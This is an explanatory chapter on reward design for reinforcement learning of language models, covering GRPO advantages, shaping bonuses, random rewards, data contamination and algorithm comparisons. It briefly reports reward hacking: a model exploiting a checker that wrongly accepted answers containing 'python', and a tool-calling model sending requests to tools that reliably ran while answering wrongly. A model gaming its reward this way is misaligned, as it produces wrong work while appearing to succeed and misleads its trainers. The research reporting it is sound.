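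Testing four algorithms with five rewards takes five times as many training runs as testing them with one. Using several rewards is also unnecessary when the reward is itself the task, as when researchers want to know which algorithm gets the highest score in a game. For other benchmarks, McLean and colleagues propose a minimum that requires fewer runs. Developers should number every version of the reward, and researchers should report which version they used and rerun older methods on it instead of copying published scores.

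## Outcome, shaped and random rewards in training language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models, mostly with PPO and related algorithms. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. For open-ended chat, the reward usually comes from people's ratings or a model fitted to them, as in the GPT-4o update. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the result by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running tests on the code. Researchers call training on these checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

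The simplest reward for training a language model is an outcome reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is extremely sparse because it comes after the last token of a solution that can be thousands of tokens long. It can still work because a language model, unlike an untrained robot, can often solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning begins.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

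Much of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the variant of PPO without a critic. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, note that dropping the critic saves memory. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group:

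$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

4. Every token in answer i gets the advantage A_i, and PPO's clipped objective makes the tokens of better answers more likely and those of worse answers less likely. Many implementations also penalise the model for moving far from where it started.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. If the designer punishes mistakes by using rewards of 1 and −1 instead, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, but the advantages are the same. Apart from the effect of the tiny number ε, adding a constant to every reward in a group or multiplying every reward by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. In tabular Q-learning, adding the same constant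 would have changed how the agent explores.

What matters is the share of answers that are right:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If every answer to a problem has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens often with hard problems. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of getting all eight answers wrong.

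*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes two common modifications to GRPO. DAPO filters out groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation.

An outcome reward can be misspecified like any other, because the checker can be wrong. A checker that compares text may reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2, and weak tests may accept a faulty program. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct checker.

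### Why a tiny bonus can have a large effect

A designer might add a small bonus to get some signal out of failed groups, expecting that a small number can do little harm. Division by the standard deviation defeats this precaution. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, and one earns a bonus of 0.01 for tidy formatting. The mean is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.0043, so the tidy answer gets an advantage of 0.0075/0.0043 = 1.73. It would have got the same advantage if the bonus had been 1. (Implementations that divide by n − 1 in the standard deviation give 1.5 in both cases.)

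| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.01 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0.01 | 1.00, 1.00, −1.01, −0.99 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1.01 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

The bonus hardly matters when some answers are right and others wrong, but it alone determines the advantages when the answers are all right or all wrong. This is hard to predict from the reward formula, which gives correctness a hundred times the weight of tidiness. Setting ε to 0.0001 does little to limit the bonus's effect, since the advantage in the second row is still 1.69.

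The same bonus has a different effect in PPO. Suppose the critic correctly predicts an average reward of 0.0025 for this problem, and the advantages across the whole batch have a standard deviation of 0.4. The tidy answer then gets a normalized advantage of about 0.0075/0.4, or 0.02. With a bonus of 1, it would get about 1.9. Dr. GRPO also keeps small bonuses small. Here, a shaping reward could be harmless with one algorithm and dominate training with a closely related one.

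Potential-based shaping has no effect in standard GRPO. If the final potential is zero, the undiscounted shaping rewards for each answer add up to the negative of the prompt's potential. This total is the same for every answer in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes it. An algorithm can benefit from such shaping only if it uses the rewards token by token or step by step instead of adding them up first.

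Partial credit for failed answers can thus restart learning and still teach the wrong thing. If a model that should repair software gets credit for opening files and running tests, it will learn from every failed group to do those things, whether or not they lead to a repair. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs that went wrong, describes a project that tried to teach a model with 14 billion parameters to fix bugs in full software repositories. Training collapsed at first, and in later versions it was stable but the model still wasn't learning. When the reward is above zero but the share of solved problems stays flat, Verma advises checking whether the model can reach a solution at all.

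Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to answer requests by calling software tools, sometimes in chains where later calls need the results of earlier ones. When they rewarded calls that ran without an error, but gave no separate reward for valid tool names and arguments, the model sent most requests to a few tools that reliably ran. It earned the reward for running them but gave wrong answers.

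### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards by where in the output they are given. An outcome reward comes only at the last token, a step-level reward at the end of each reasoning step, and a token-level reward at every token. Many systems combine these approaches by inspecting the steps but adding the results into one number for the whole answer, which standard GRPO can use directly.

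Kulkarni and colleagues gave each answer up to ten points. The model earned one point for the right format, up to three for valid tool names and arguments, one if every call ran, and five for the correct final answer. They then removed parts of the reward without changing the training algorithm. The table shows accuracy by the number of calls a request needed.

| Reward | Overall | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 6 calls |
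|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer only | 66.2% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Also calls that run | 63.6% | 87.3% | 12.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Also valid names and arguments | 71.3% | 95.2% | 14.7% | 22.2% | 0% |
| All parts | 98.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 67.5% | 90.0% | 14.7% | 24.4% | 0% |

The first row is as expected with GRPO, because once the model has mastered the format, a group in which no answer completes the chain has equal rewards and gives no update. The last row shows that more detailed feedback isn't enough either, since that reward penalised correct solutions that took a different route from the reference. The full reward gives the maximum to any valid sequence of calls with a correct answer, so solving every request is still the best policy where the model can do it.

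Kulkarni and colleagues gave the correct answer half the points because, with lower weights, the model ended up making valid calls but giving wrong answers. The untrained model reached 79.6 per cent when shown three examples in the prompt, more than it reached after training with any of the partial rewards.

#### Sub-questions in mathematics

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, used two kinds of step reward in succession. The first applies to problems for which fewer than half of eight answers are right. The model then gets a chain of easier sub-questions before the main one, and the reward is

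$$R = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{sub-questions right before the first mistake}}{\text{all sub-questions}} + 0.5 \times [\text{everything right}]$$

If a model gets only the third of four sub-questions wrong, its reward is 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25. The correct fourth answer adds nothing, so the model can't gain reward by guessing at sub-questions after its first mistake.

In the second stage, the model works on the original problems again. A wrong answer earns 0, which prevents a short, fluent, wrong answer from scoring higher than a correct one. For a right answer, another language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, backtracking or mistaken, and the reward rises with the share of useful steps and falls slowly with length. But GRPO compares answers within a group, so it can push the model away from a correct answer. If three right answers earn 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 and a wrong one earns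 0, the mean is 0.5 and the third right answer gets an advantage of −0.74.

Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests was 55.8 per cent after training on final answers alone, 65.9 per cent after the sub-question stage and 66.4 per cent after both stages. The second stage mainly shortened answers, by about 16 per cent. Two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, so small differences mean little, but a gain of ten points is large. Some of it may not come from the denser reward, because the sub-questions also give the model information about how to break a problem down, which the final-answer reward does not.

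### Random rewards

Shao and others (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, but it still changes the model. If each of eight answers has a 50 per cent chance of a reward, all eight rewards are the same in fewer than 1 per cent of groups, so almost every group produces an update of normal size. Without clipping, these updates would push in no particular direction on average, so an explanation has to account for why they improved the model overall.

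#### Clipping

Shao and others suspected that random rewards improved accuracy because of PPO's clipping rule, which GRPO inherits. With a limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.9 never meets the limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Clipping might therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do, which would raise accuracy if those tendencies usually lead to correct answers.

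Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue against it in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping under random rewards and conclude that clipping provides no useful learning signal. Clipping instead lowers the policy's entropy, making its answers more predictable, but they found that lower entropy was not enough to improve accuracy.

#### Problems the model had seen before

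Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the test problems had been in Qwen's original training data. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem's text and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly reproduced the remaining text for 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems, and gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Neither model exactly completed any problem from LiveMathBench, a newer test.

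This is very strong evidence of contamination. Wu and colleagues tested whether contamination explained the effect of random rewards by training Qwen on new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved accuracy steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

They also found that the standard chat format considerably lowered Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500. Much of what looked like learning brought the model back to the score it could already reach without that format, so some of the gain with correct rewards was not new mathematical ability either.

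#### A strong starting model

Chen and colleagues do not think contamination fully explains the gains from random rewards, because they also found gains in Llama and QwQ models. They propose that a model's strength matters, since random rewards do harm by reinforcing wrong answers and a more accurate model produces fewer of them. In a group of eight answers, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time has an average of 0.4 rewarded wrong answers, compared with 2.8 for a model that is right 30 per cent of the time. This explains why a strong model would suffer less, but does not by itself explain why it would improve.

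#### What the newer experiments add

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the model that writes the answers from the model that learns from them. They used two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, after its developers had begun training it on more selective data. Each version wrote a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. They then trained both versions on both sets, with identical random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates.

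| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Best run after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

Within each pair of rows, both versions learned from the same mistakes, with the same ones rewarded, so the number of rewarded wrong answers can't explain why the later version gained more. Contamination probably doesn't explain it either, because the problems were synthetic.

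The average gain in the second row comes mostly from one run, which gained 66.5 points out of a total of 72 (16 runs × 4.5). The other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Random rewards seem to help here only in the occasional run that happens to reinforce something useful. This may help reconcile these results with those of Wu and colleagues, who saw unstable training and no reliable gain, because a few runs could easily miss a rare success. The two studies also used different models and problems.

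Mao and colleagues then replaced the problems with meaningless strings of tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When the prompt contained only meaningless tokens, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent. The instruction apparently leads the model to use methods it already has, and random updates can sometimes make it use them more.

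The same team tested this on versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its development. Even correct rewards barely helped versions from early in pre-training. In later versions, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. Some runs with random rewards improved greatly, but only in versions trained after the switch to more selective data. A version's starting accuracy poorly predicted how much it could learn. Two versions that started at 3.5 per cent reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs with correct rewards.

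Contamination remains the best-supported explanation for much of the original result on MATH-500. It does not explain every case, and the experiments with OLMo-2 are good evidence that the starting model determines what a given reward can do. So for language models, the learning context should include the starting model as well as the algorithm and its settings.

Nobody has settled how much the algorithm contributes. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and others trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the checker's verdicts on some of the problems. With 40 per cent reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, close to the 75.9 per cent reached with correct rewards. Reversing half the verdicts left the rewards with no overall connection to correctness, and the model learned nothing. Random rewards had succeeded with GRPO on a related mathematical model,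 but the two experiments differed in algorithm, model and kind of noise, so comparing them can't show why the results differed.

### PPO, GRPO and DAPO compared

Direct comparisons of the algorithms give conflicting results. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to call tools for Spanish-speaking users. The model tended to pick the right tool but fill in the details in English, for example asking a shop for "gluten-free bread" when the user had written "pan sin gluten". *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) left the language model unchanged and trained a small network to choose the workflow, tools and length limits for each question. Kulkarni and colleagues compared GRPO and DAPO, but not PPO, on chained tool calls.

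| Task and measure | PPO | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish tool calls, fully correct | 58.4% | 66.9% | – |
| Configuring Qwen, average of two tests | 46.3% | 42.6% | – |
| Configuring Gemini, average of two tests | 44.2% | 45.4% | – |
| Chained tool calls, accuracy | – | 97.2% | 93.2% |

GRPO's lead in Spanish is uncertain. In another comparison with what appears to be the same reward, Chauhan and colleagues report 55.3 per cent for GRPO, below the 58.4 per cent for PPO in the table. They do not report repeated runs. GRPO also sampled eight answers per prompt while PPO sampled only one, so the two algorithms learned from different kinds of data.

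In the configuration study, whether PPO or GRPO does better depends on which language model the network controls. The study may also have used different rewards for the two algorithms. Taparia and colleagues write that PPO with shaped rewards did better and that GRPO struggled with a sparse reward for correctness alone. If the rewards differed, the result can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the reward.

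Kulkarni and colleagues held the reward fixed and included a third algorithm, a version of GRPO that averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch. It reached 98.6 per cent. All three algorithms ended with high rewards, but their rewards rose at different rates. DAPO's average reward was around 0.9 of the maximum after 100 updates. Standard GRPO stayed near 0.73 from about update 100 to 350 and improved sharply after 400. A designer who stopped at update 300 would have seen DAPO clearly ahead and might have blamed the reward for GRPO's poor results. Differences remained on the longest chains, where DAPO solved 70 per cent of requests with six calls and standard GRPO solved 95 per cent.

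The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers' claim that the reward, and not the algorithm, drives performance. They tested several rewards with one algorithm and several algorithms with one reward, so they never tried the weaker rewards with DAPO or standard GRPO, either of which might have done better with them. The three algorithms are also closely related, and we can't tell from the experiment how PPO would have done.

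To show that a reward's effect depends on the algorithm, a study has to vary both the reward and the algorithm, and two of these studies did. Chauhan and colleagues tripled the reward on the tokens that fill in the details of a call, because the language goes wrong there.

| Weight on the details | GRPO: right language | GRPO: fully correct | PPO: right language | PPO: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
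| 1 | 74.0% | 55.3% | 71.1% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 50.8% | 25.9% |

The same change improved GRPO slightly but made PPO much worse. PPO's starting score is uncertain, because Chauhan and colleagues also report it as 58.4 per cent elsewhere, but the fall is more than 19 points whichever figure is right. They attribute the fall to PPO normalising advantages across a whole batch of different prompts. That is plausible, but they did not test PPO without this normalisation. They also did not repeat the runs, so a single bad PPO run could account for much of the gap.

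Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison of rewards using GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies the limit on policy changes to whole answers instead of single tokens.

| Reward | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 55.8% | 61.6% |
| Sub-questions, then step quality | 66.4% | 66.9% |

The denser reward helped both algorithms, by 10.6 points with GRPO and 5.3 with GSPO. GSPO led by nearly six points with rewards for final answers only, but the denser reward almost erased that lead. A team's estimate of the benefit of switching to GSPO would therefore depend on which reward it used.
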